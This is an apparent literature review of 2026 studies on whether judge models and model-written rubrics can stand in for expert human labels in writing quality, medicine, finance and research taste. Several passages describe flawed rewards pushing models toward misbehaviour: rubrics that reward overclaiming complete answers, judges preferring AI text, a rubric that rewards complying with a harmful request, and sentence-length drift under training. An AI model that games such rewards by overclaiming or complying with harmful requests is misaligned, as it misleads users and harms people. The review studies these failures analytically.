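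Ashok and May's result is harder to reconcile with that finding, because they did just mix human and synthetic data. Their human examples came from the same datasets as the tests and probably showed the model something about the task that GPT-3.5's examples lacked. In the fixed-budget study, by contrast, the human summaries were probably worse than the synthetic ones. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of targeted human data could raise the limit on what synthetic data can achieve more cheaply. Finding out would require comparing how much the same set of human labels helps as seed data, as a check and as a correction, which none of these studies did.

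## Can models judge fine differences in the quality of writing?

Most preference data can't test Mu and colleagues' expectation that essays would still need human labels. If one of two essays contains a factual error or stops halfway through, a judge can pick the other without being able to judge prose. A proper test needs pairs in which both texts are correct and complete, but one is better written.

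### Judging without easy cues

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, WritingPreferenceBench. Two creative writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poems and historical fiction to slogans and apology letters, and 20 models wrote five responses to each task. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the task. Trained annotators scored responses from 0 to 3, where 3 means creative enough to publish and 2 means competent but predictable. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators ranked the texts the same way, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs. Models wrote every text, so a judge can't succeed by picking out human writing.

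Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The 14 judge models, which were given only a prompt, averaged 53.9%, and seven reward models averaged 58.2%. The best judge reached 68.7% in English. The best reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

The paper credits the 81.8% to a type of reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. But the other two models of this type scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English. Reasoning didn't help the prompted judges either, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. Something else must explain the result, and the paper doesn't identify it. The result is still important because it shows that a model with only 7 billion parameters can recover most of these annotators' preferences from the text alone, so the much larger judges that failed probably didn't do so for lack of size.

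Some of their failures look systematic. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%, and three scored 17%. Guessing at random would score about 50%, so these judges seem to have followed a standard that the annotators did not share. Judging from the scores, this category has only about 23 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, but 17% is 33 points below chance.

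The benchmark itself has faults. The preferred English texts vary in length three times as much as the rejected ones, so many pairs can't be closely matched in length. Two of the reward models have identical English results in every genre, which is probably a copying mistake. Only two of the three annotators had to agree on a pair, so some labels are doubtful and even an excellent judge would score below 100%.

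More recent judges have done little better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, one of them with and without reasoning, on 263 of the pairs. The average was 57.8%. Qwen3-32B with reasoning scored highest, at 63.9%, and GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, which could be chance on so few pairs. Giving the judges a rubric made almost no difference.

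The judges' errors came partly from position bias. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and GPT-5.2 chose the same position both times in 46% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 62%. These pairs count as half right, which implies that DeepSeek was right on about 72% of the remaining pairs and GPT-5.2 on about 55%. A developer could therefore get fairly useful labels from DeepSeek by discarding every verdict that changes with the order, but would lose most of the data. Doing the same with GPT-5.2 would barely improve its labels.

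### Expert and lay readers

Human labels of writing also depend heavily on who gives them. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same brief, which contained 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen in the passage. The writers and 131 lay readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own. Three writers and five lay readers saw each pair, and the majority decided.

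In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut each book into passages, had GPT-4o summarise them, and trained each copy to turn the summaries back into the author's own text. The passage that the writers had to emulate was not in the training data.

| Share of pairs in which readers preferred the human passage | Experts | Lay readers |
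|---|---|---|
| Better writing, AI with excerpts in its prompt | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Better writing, AI fine-tuned on the author's books | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Closer to the author's style, AI with excerpts in its prompt | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Closer to the author's style, AI fine-tuned on the author's books | 18.9% | 20.0% |

According to the abstract, lay readers consistently preferred the AI's writing, but with 150 pairs, 44.0% is not clearly different from 50%. Before fine-tuning, they had no clear preference between passages that experts found easy to tell apart. They also hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the writing, scoring between 0.07 and 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts scored between 0.41 and 0.67.

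Lay readers mostly explained their choices by how clear a passage was or how well it flowed. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. Experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view and how particular images or sentences worked. If a developer hires ordinary crowdworkers to label literary prose, the labels will reflect little of what experts notice. Agreement with those crowdworkers is therefore very weak evidence that a judge model can assess literary prose, and a model that disagrees with them may be right.

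Expert taste is not fully settled either. When the researchers revealed which passages were AI-generated, one writer said they had been "looking primarily for just readability", and several lost confidence in their own judgement.

### Books instead of labels

The change between the two rounds came from fine-tuning GPT-4o on published books, without anyone labelling its outputs. The model needed far more of this text than fits in a prompt. Fine-tuning used, on average, 583 times as many tokens as the 20 excerpts and instructions. The result is evidence against a need for new human labels, but also evidence for the value of human writing, since no synthetic text replaced the authors' work.

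In this comparison, the AI beat talented writers who were imitating another author, which is easier than beating an author such as Ottessa Moshfegh in her own style. The passages were also too short to test plot or structure. Training wasn't the only difference between the two rounds, since the first used three models and 50 authors and the second used one model and 30 authors.

GPT-4o learned to write well, but people still judged the results. A developer who wants to train a general writing assistant by reinforcement learning needs a judge that can recognise good prose. For a model to supply the labels synthetically, training on the books would have to make it better at judging prose as well as writing it.

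### Information missing from the score

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether judges lack knowledge or only fail to express it. It examines the internals of two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters. The judges rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Three people with a background in summarisation research and five crowdworkers had already rated the same summaries.

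The researchers trained probes on the judges' internal activations in four steps:

1. The judge reads the criterion, the scale and the summary. Just before it gives a score, the researchers record its activations at a layer near the output.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once, breaks the recording into parts.
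3. On 1,280 of the summaries, the researchers pick out the features that are active unusually often when experts gave a high rating, or unusually often when they gave a low one. This leaves 42 to 87 features for each criterion.
4. A simple regression learns to predict the expert rating from those features, and the researchers test it on the other 320 summaries.

A probe trained on expert ratings may outperform a judge that has not seen them simply because the probe has learned how generous the experts are. The researchers therefore also trained a regression to predict the ratings from the judge's output alone, using the probabilities it gave to the scores 1 to 5. Anything the probe can predict beyond what this regression predicts must come from information missing from those probabilities.

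| Agreement with experts | Crowdworkers | Judge's score (Gemma, Qwen) | Judge's output, refitted | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.50, 0.59 | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Consistency | −0.35 | 0.64, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.57 | 0.56, 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.42, −0.11 | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.56, 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.41, 0.36 | 0.54, 0.59 |

Here too, 0 means the ratings agree as much as they would by chance, and a negative number means they agree less than that. The crowdworkers' figures cover all 1,600 summaries, and the other figures cover the 320 test summaries.

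The model judges agreed with the experts much more than the crowdworkers did on everything except fluency. On relevance, they agreed with the experts slightly more than a single expert agreed with the other two, which averaged 0.42. The crowdworkers gave a summary much the same score on all four criteria, while the experts distinguished between them. For this task, models are a better source of cheap labels than crowdworkers.

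On fluency, the models' errors came mostly from how they used the rating scale. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5, but Gemma matched the experts' score only 13% of the time and was usually too harsh. Its instructions were to penalise capitalisation errors, and every summary in the dataset is in lower case. Even so, its ranking of the summaries agreed weakly with the experts' ranking. Refitting the output accounts for about 80% of the difference between Gemma's score and the probe's, and about 70% for Qwen. Only the remaining difference is evidence that the models contain information missing from their output.

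The result is clearer for coherence, where refitting only moved Gemma from 0.50 to 0.51 but the probe reached 0.68. The activations evidently contained information about coherence that the score left out. Developers may find a way to make the score reflect it.

The probes still needed expert ratings of 1,280 summaries, and they don't show that the judge uses the information when scoring. The summaries also come from older systems that made cruder mistakes than current models do, so a probe might have learned to recognise bad systems. That can't be the whole explanation, since a regression on surface properties such as sentence length and punctuation never got above 0.14. But news summaries are very different from fiction, and "fluency" here means little more than grammatical sentences.

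### Novel or merely odd

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to literary judgement by assessing individual phrases. Twenty-six professional writers read passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and from language models. For each phrase they marked, they recorded whether it made sense alone, whether it fitted its context and whether it was novel. A phrase counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

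Researchers often measure originality automatically, by how rarely a sequence of words appears in a huge collection of text. The writers judged the rarest quarter of phrases not creative about 91% of the time. For example, GPT-5 wrote of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a rare phrase that did not fit the passage. One writer admired a human author's description of the bottom of the heart as the place "where blood gathers", although its word sequences are quite ordinary.

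Leading models were much better than chance at finding the phrases that writers called novel. On a separate dataset, a judge model's novelty ratings also matched expert preferences better than the automatic measure did. The models were worse at spotting phrases that did not fit their context. A judge with this weakness could reward novel phrases that do not fit, and a model trained on its labels would learn to write more of them.

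### Learning the criteria from expert work

If published books can improve a writer, they may also improve a judge. In October 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues tried this in *Aligning Autoresearch* with a method they call reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR).

They first showed that current judges needed the help. They removed a section from a well-written computer science paper, had a model write a replacement of about the same length, and asked GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 which version was better. The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 supplied the method for writing rubrics, the model's version won every time. Those rubrics listed all the claims and results that a section might mention, so they rewarded introductions that crammed in the whole paper and penalised authors for sensibly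 leaving things out.

Judge models have shown a similar preference in fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people found human and AI stories about equally good on nine of 11 qualities and slightly preferred the AI stories on the other two. The judge model strongly favoured the AI stories and gave every one of them full marks on several qualities, including originality.

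RL-XAR assumes that the expert's text is better than the AI's and looks for criteria that score it higher. One model follows general instructions to write a rubric for each missing section, and a judge scores the human and AI versions against it. Another model then sees the cases where the AI version won and rewrites the instructions to widen the gap in the human's favour, "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". In a trial with 13 papers, the average score of the human sections on held-out papers rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the AI's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded selectivity and concision over coverage.

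The researchers then used rubrics learned this way as the reward for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. They repeated the experiment with stories, using public-domain books, and with highly rated Wikipedia articles. GPT-5.6 scored the results on a scale where the human text gets 10:

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
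| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

These scores favour the trained model because it had practised on the learned rubrics and its rivals had not. On the one set of paper rubrics it never trained on, its score rose from 8.4 to 9.6, tying with Claude Opus 5.5. In blind comparisons with the original Qwen model, the researchers preferred the trained model's writing in 16 of 18 comparisons on sections of their own papers and 19 of 20 on stories. These margins are large, but the tests were very small and the judges had invented the method.

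The weak Wikipedia result seems to come from the judge. A smaller judge given the learned rubrics still ranked AI text above human text for Wikipedia articles and stories. Good criteria are therefore not enough if the judge can't assess whether a text meets them.

### Is it quality or authorship?

A rubric that separates human from AI writing might be detecting AI authorship rather than bad prose. The best evidence against this comes from human papers that the researchers had sorted by writing quality. The learned rubrics scored the best papers 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's writing, the middling ones 0.95 above and the worst 0.37 above. A rubric that detected only human authorship would not be expected to favour the better-written papers. But even the worst papers scored above GPT-5.6's writing, so authorship may still account for part of the gap.

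Training also exposed weaknesses in the rubrics. After one round, the model scored 11.0 on the paper rubrics it had trained on but only 7.0 on the next set, where the untrained model had scored 10.4. Later rounds fixed this. In the stories, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals, and the rubric scores did not reveal the problem. The researchers had to add a separate reward, computed by a short program, to bring the average back to about 20 words.

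WritingPreferenceBench could help to show whether a rubric measures the quality of prose or only detects AI writing. Models wrote all of its texts, so detecting AI writing would not help a rubric choose between them. A rubric that captures something about quality should beat the judges' accuracy of 50-odd per cent.

### Can expert taste be learned?

This evidence could mean that expert taste is hard to teach with synthetic data. Judges stayed close to chance on WritingPreferenceBench through several generations of models, and neither reasoning nor rubrics changed their accuracy much. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes Zou and Xu's argument against rubrics, which is that a rubric fixes in advance what counts as quality, while a good piece of creative writing may be valuable in a way that nobody anticipated. This is a fair objection to RL-XAR, which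 still ends in a list of criteria. But it doesn't imply that models can't learn taste, since Zou and Xu themselves fine-tune models on reasoning that experts have written out.

The evidence better fits the other reading, that models can learn taste from existing expert work. A small reward model did well on the same pairs on which much larger judges did poorly. Fine-tuning on books reversed the experts' preference in a single step. Experts also agree with one another far more than lay readers do, so there is a shared standard to learn, though some of their remaining disagreement is surely legitimate difference of taste. However, none of these experiments compared existing expert work with a large set of new expert labels, so new labels might still help.

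The second reading also depends on people more than it first appears to. RL-XAR doesn't need people to label a model's output, but someone has to decide which texts are expert. For its rubrics, the researchers chose stories by Pulitzer and Nobel prize winners and articles that Wikipedia's editors had marked as good. The method therefore relies on judgements that prize juries and editors made years earlier for other reasons.

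The method treats the human text as the better one in every pair. That was a safe assumption while experts preferred human writing 83% of the time, but with the fine-tuned GPT-4o it would have been wrong in 62% of pairs, and a rubric built on it would have penalised the better passage. Once models write as well as the experts they learn from, authorship no longer works as a label, and somebody has to read both passages and choose. Existing work also reflects the taste of its time. Public-domain fiction is mostly about a century old or older, so a model trained on it may learn to write well by the standards of that period rather than today's.

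## Can models write the criteria for expert work?

A doctor's preference between two answers about chest pain does not show why one is better, and it applies only to those two. Developers have therefore begun asking experts to list what a good answer to a particular question must contain. The doctor writes the list once, and a judge model can check any number of answers against it.

For HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and assigned points to them. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) found that judge models were better at telling a physician's answer from a deliberately poor one with these specific criteria than with general ones such as accuracy and completeness. A small judge model gave the physicians' answers only about 37% of the available points. Experts can apparently list more of what an answer needs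 than they include when they write one.

Part of the human work has moved from choosing between answers to specifying what they should contain. A model might be able to do this too, but it would have only the question to work from, whereas the rubrics learned from expert prose were based on an expert's text.

### From criteria to a reward

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, set out the usual arithmetic. A judge model reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion, so that sₖ is 1 if it meets criterion k and 0 if it does not. Each criterion has a weight wₖ, and the answer's score is

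S = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

In one of their examples, a user asks for the investment strategy and operating history of every company on the NASDAQ exchange, which no single answer could cover. A rubric that a model wrote in the ordinary way gave three points each for listing all the companies, describing their strategies and describing their histories. It gave another ten points for criteria such as reliable sources and clear organisation. An honest answer that explains the problem and offers a method for studying a few firms loses the first nine points, so it can score at most 10 of the 19 points, or 0.53. An answer that covers only some famous companies could get full marks if the judge accepts it as complete.

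In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training depends on how many standard deviations each answer's score is from the group's average. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.21. Training makes the first answer more likely (+1.4), makes the last less likely (−1.4) and leaves the other two unchanged. A criterion that all four answers meet adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect. A rubric of sensible criteria is therefore useless for training if none of them separates the better answers from the worse.

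### One judge, two rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether models can write criteria that distinguish better answers from worse ones. It used 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference, taken from existing datasets on chat, instruction following, science, coding and safety. Nine annotators, who were practitioners or doctoral students in computer science and related fields, wrote criteria after seeing only the requests. Two of them worked independently on each request, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, usually into four to six yes-or-no questions. The same judge model then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human one.

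| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Extra computation did not close the gap. When GPT-4o mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% however many it sampled. Letting the models revise their rubrics didn't help either. But two criteria drawn at random from the human list raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy to 75.4%.

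The criteria themselves caused most of the problem, since people also judged poorly with the model's rubrics. Two people judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini.

One request in the benchmark was for Java code that would convert queries for an SQL database into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and "handle all the cases". This is not realistic. The human rubric asked for an answer that admits as much, states which cases it supports and provides code for those. The model's rubric asked for a particular software library that the user had never mentioned and treated "all the cases" as a firm requirement. One answer claimed to cover everything but did not, and the other admitted the limit and covered a stated subset. The honest answer wins under the human rubric. Under the model's rubric it loses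 for being incomplete, so a developer who used that rubric as a reward would be training a model to overclaim. (The example is only an illustration. Elsewhere Zhang and colleagues describe the two answers to this request quite differently, as code that does not compile and a skeleton with the conversion left as comments.)

Models may be able to identify such requests as impossible but fail to apply this when they write a rubric. For the NASDAQ question, Fu and colleagues had a model write criteria in five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist) and pooled the results. The pooled rubric gave three points each for admitting that full coverage is impractical, recognising that the request may be infeasible, and offering a method instead of a list. An answer that falsely claims to be complete now loses at least nine of 25 points, so it can score at most 0.64. Nobody labelled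 any answers for this, though people chose the five roles and wrote the prompts for them.

### What the gap measures

RubricBench's pairs are far from typical. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair if the request contained several requirements, if judging it involved repeated errors of reasoning, or if the rejected answer was misleadingly attractive because it was at least one and a half times as long as the other, better formatted or more confident in tone. This is a sensible way to collect hard cases, but a judge that favours long answers is bound to do badly on them. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 38.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was evidently following the misleading features. The benchmark shows that human criteria help a judge resist those features, but not how much a developer would lose by using model-written criteria on ordinary prompts.

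People also supplied the rubrics and the verdicts. In another example, a user asks how much "120000 for 30 year" will yield in savings but gives no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric accepted a calculation that assumed 3%. Some users would surely prefer an estimate with the assumption stated. If annotators share a convention on such matters, their rubrics will predict their colleagues' verdicts even where the model's criteria are equally defensible. The paper counts between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria as hallucinated because they match nothing on the human list, but some of these may be good criteria that the annotators left out.

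The models' own rubrics did worst on safety. Gemini 3 Flash judged only 25% to 29% of the safety pairs correctly with its own criteria, compared with about 90% with human ones. When a user asked for a lurid description of a celebrity's headless body, the model's rubric rewarded vivid detail and had no criterion for refusing. A rubric derived from a harmful request tends to describe how to comply with it. Fixing this probably doesn't require a person to write criteria for each request, since Mu and colleagues had already shown that a judge can apply a single written refusal policy to thousands of requests.

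### Criteria learned from preferences

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, replied in June that models had been given the wrong task. When a model has to describe a good answer, it lists virtues such as clarity and completeness, which both answers in a hard pair usually have. Their method starts instead from pairs whose ranking is already known:

1. A model sees the preferred and the rejected answer and proposes criteria that the preferred one meets better.
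2. The researchers pool the proposals into a bank of about 1,000 criteria. They train a small network to choose the criteria that suit a prompt, and learn a weight for each one, so that preferred answers win by a clear margin.
3. They find the pairs that this system ranks wrongly or only just gets right. A model writes plausible but inferior answers to the same prompts, and the researchers extract new criteria from these close contests.

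The bank of criteria is frozen after three rounds. For a new prompt, the network picks six criteria without seeing any answers. As the judge on RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B was 59.0% accurate with its own rubrics, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with the human rubrics.

The meaning of this near-tie depends on who ranked the training pairs. The paper's limitations section states that training did not incorporate human annotations, but the 36,591 pairs came from HelpSteer3, where human annotators supplied the preferences. RubricBench drew some of its own pairs from the same collection, though Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with the test. Training therefore appears to have used many human preference labels. The experiment shows that existing labels of this kind can replace much of the need for new human rubrics, but not that a model can work out the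 criteria unaided. This is still useful to developers, because the labels already exist and the same bank worked with four other judge models, at 77% to 82%.

The learned criteria may also reflect the benchmark's traps more than any expertise. One criterion per prompt was enough to reach 81.5%. Coding and science make up nearly half of RubricBench, but criteria specific to those fields account for only 34 of the 45,693 selections the paper counts. Safety criteria account for almost a third of selections, although only 7% of the pairs concern safety. On three broader benchmarks, the judge averaged 87.2% with the learned criteria and 87.0% with no rubric.

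The learned and human criteria also disagreed on 27% of pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. Sun and colleagues found that the bank had no criterion for whether an answer had done the task. When a user asked for help polishing a personal statement, the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the revised text. When a user pasted 29 numbers without explanation, they favoured a shaky calculation over a clarifying question.

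The two kinds of criteria made nearly independent errors. Both failed on 42 pairs, compared with about 33 expected if their errors were unrelated. Errors overlapped far more among the nine judge models in Kohli's panel. Human rubrics therefore seem to contain information that the learned ones lack, and combining the two could well work better than using either alone.

### Physicians' criteria

RubricBench's annotators knew about computing, so the benchmark can't show whether models can write medical criteria. In one HealthBench conversation, a woman in labour at a small rural health post without a surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric gives ten points for telling her that staff will arrange an urgent transfer. It gives seven for advising her to raise her hips and not push the umbilical cord back if it slips out before the baby. It deducts ten for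 suggesting manoeuvres that a person in labour can't perform on herself.

Dhole had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, write a rubric from the question alone. The rubric covered the transfer and the main warning signs, but not what the woman could do in the meantime. Five of its ten criteria also subtract points for good behaviour, such as not playing down the urgency, so an answer that met all ten would gain 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. Part of the model's failure was therefore clerical: it gave points the wrong sign, which a better prompt or a simple check could fix.

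For each of 300 questions, Dhole scored one physician-written answer twice, once with the model's rubric and once with the physicians' rubric. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.43 when the model wrote its rubrics unaided. It rose to 0.47 when the model saw physicians' rubrics for 20 random questions, and to 0.55 when it saw those for the 20 most similar questions, a method called RubricRAG. RubricRAG uses the physicians' rubrics as seed data, so it extends their work to more questions but still depends on it.

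Newer models write better rubrics, but a developer can't tell from a correlation whether those rubrics are good enough to train on. Two rubrics may agree only because both reward things that good answers already contain. In October 2026, Skalnes, Price and colleagues tested this directly on 105 HealthBench questions in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They had GPT-5.6-Terra edit its own answers until the answers met every criterion in a model-written rubric, then checked how many more of the physicians' criteria the answers met. They also had it edit the answers to fail every criterion in that rubric.

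| Author of the rubric | Physicians' criteria gained, as a share of those previously missed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | no reliable gain |
| Qwen3.8-27B | no reliable gain |

By contrast, when the edited answers failed a model's rubric, they no longer met 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had met before. Models and physicians seem to agree on the basics, which a strong model's answer already includes, but disagree on what that answer still lacks. A developer could use these rubrics to detect that a model has got worse, but they would be a poor guide for improving a strong model.

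The edits that made answers fail also cut them to 42% of their length on average, which exaggerates the damage, because a much shorter answer will miss many criteria whoever wrote them. But the pattern held when Skalnes and colleagues edited answers to change one criterion at a time, which left them at 92% of their length or more. Between 82% and 87% of the single improvements did not help with any of the physicians' criteria, while only 47% to 57% of the single failures did no harm.

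The study's lack of a second set of physicians' rubrics is a harder problem. Doctors differ about what an answer should include, so meeting one doctor's criteria might barely raise an answer's score on another's. If the gain were only 15%, Opus 5's 11% would be close to human performance. If it were 60%, the model's criteria would be missing most of what doctors share.

Training a model also differs from editing an answer. Fu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote. The version trained on the five-role rubrics scored 3.4 points higher on the hard part of HealthBench than the best version trained on single-role rubrics. Better model-written criteria can therefore improve results on physicians' criteria. The two findings are compatible if the small model still lacked many of the basics.

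### Analysts' criteria

Results for models are more favourable in finance. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built largely at the company LinqAlpha. Experts write general guidance once and screen a bank of 200 typical tasks. For each new question, GPT-5.6 Sol looks up or calculates every figure that a correct answer should contain, and Claude Opus 5 reopens the sources and checks the work. A program then enforces rules such as giving most of the points to what the user asked for.

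For each of 45 questions, three analysts chose whether they would rather grade with the system's rubric or an expert-written one from a published benchmark, without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated rubric 107 times and the expert one 21 times, with seven ties. Three of the 45 expert rubrics contained errors, such as a claim that revenue had declined in two Intel divisions where it had grown.

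The analysts were in-house, so they may have been used to how the system works. The two kinds of rubric also used different point scales, which made them easy to tell apart even without labels. All three analysts objected to a generated rubric that gave half its points to a new chief executive's name and start date, when the question was mostly about the share price. The researchers did not train a model on the rubrics, so the test shows only that analysts like them for grading.

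The contrast with medicine probably arises because the models in finance were missing figures that they could look up. On one of the three benchmarks, simpler methods of writing rubrics named between 65% and 92% of what the experts checked, but gave the expert's expected figure for only a fifth to a third of the criteria. FinAutoRubric gave it for 61%. This fell to 42% without the rounds of review and only to 56% without the task bank, so checking the figures mattered more than the tasks that experts had screened. (The system kept the experts' general principles in both cases.) A model with search tools can find a company's revenue in a public filing, but deciding what a woman at a rural clinic can safely do for herself takes judgement about her situation, and no single document contains the answer.

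### Does paying experts prove that they are needed?

Lambert reports that laboratories still prize the human data they buy, but they may not have tested whether models could replace it. They buy the data because they expect it to help, and finding out what it contributed would mean training a second model without it. That can cost more than the data did, so a laboratory might reasonably buy expert criteria for years without knowing whether it needs them. A company whose product competes on small differences may also pay a great deal for a gain that few users would notice.

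Some of the money also goes on testing. HealthBench is a benchmark, and a developer would want physicians to write its criteria even if synthetic criteria were just as good for training, because otherwise models would write the criteria for both training and testing. Falling spending would be just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that models had learned to write the criteria, or only that developers had enough physicians' rubrics to reuse as examples.

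## Can models judge work where no standard has been written down?

Physicians can draw on settled medical practice when they list what an answer about childbirth must contain. A researcher choosing between two untested ideas has no such standard, because the field has not yet agreed which of them matters. Researchers call this kind of judgement taste, and it includes deciding which questions to ask, which methods to try and which results deserve a follow-up.

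A developer can reward a model for being right without any preference labels, because a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions and an experiment can show that one training method beats another. But a proof checker accepts dull theorems as well as important ones, so it can't be used to reward a model for taste.

### Solving a problem and choosing one

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models plan experiments on a problem they are given. They wrote eight AI research tasks, each with a numerical score to improve. A model proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. They also recruited 24 human experts to work with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. On average, the baseline took 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus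 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

The scoring function was then hidden on four of the tasks, so the model had to work out for itself what counted as progress. The ratio for an earlier model, Opus 5, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts never tried the tasks without the scoring function, so their scores might have fallen just as much.

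*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested an earlier step, choosing between research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. On the 92 pairs in the final benchmark, the researchers' estimated accuracy was 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and Opus 5 was close to the 50% expected from guessing. So a model that roughly matched the best experts at improving a given score could barely tell which proposals researchers would prefer. The contrast is large, though the two tests differ in subject as well as in the skill they measure.

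Some of the failure looks fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, although their instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Models given examples often relied on shortcuts in their explanations, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

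### What agreement can show

The researchers' agreement reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues had filtered the judgements heavily. At first the researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs. The team then had them discuss their disagreements in twos and revise their scores. Across all the revised judgements, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was no better, at 49%. It was 68% when counting only judgements where the researcher reported strong confidence afterwards, and 77% when the team also required a gap of at least two points between the scores and limited how often each proposal could appear.

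An agreement rate of 53% sounds like coin-tossing, but agreement understates accuracy when errors are independent. If two people each pick the better option with probability p, they agree with probability

A = p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.62 this gives 53%. The first round of labels is therefore consistent with each researcher being right about 62% of the time, assuming that one proposal in each pair was better. A developer could average many such labels, but experienced researchers are scarce, and TASTE suggests that making fewer, confident judgements after discussion would be a better use of their time.

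The formula fails when judges make the same mistakes. In *LitReview Arena*, 105 people with experience of writing AI papers compared literature reviews on topics they knew. The researchers also measured how often two judge models, from Qwen and DeepSeek, agreed with each other:

| Quality compared | Experts with each other | Judge models with each other | Qwen judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
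| Coverage of the literature | 83% | 78% | 59% |
| Support for claims | 56% | 75% | 55% |
| Structure | 64% | 75% | 60% |
| Suggestions for research | 56% | 74% | 62% |
| Overall usefulness | 86% | 75% | 61% |

(The accompanying text claims that experts agreed more than the judges did on structure and suggestions, but these figures show the opposite.)

Suppose DeepSeek also matched the experts on overall usefulness 61% of the time. With independent errors, the two judges would have agreed on 52% of pairs, but they agreed on 75%. They were evidently making many of the same mistakes, as the judges on Kohli's panel did. If two judges always prefer the more fluent draft, they will agree every time, including when experts find that draft shallow. Their agreement shows that they apply the same standard, and only a comparison with something outside the models can show whether it is a good one. (The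 last column slightly understates the Qwen judge, which got half credit whenever the experts chose neither draft.)

Expert judgments call for the same caution. The researchers acknowledge that experts may agree on a review's usefulness partly because they like familiar academic styles. The experts agreed with one another only 56% of the time on suggestions for research, the quality closest to taste.

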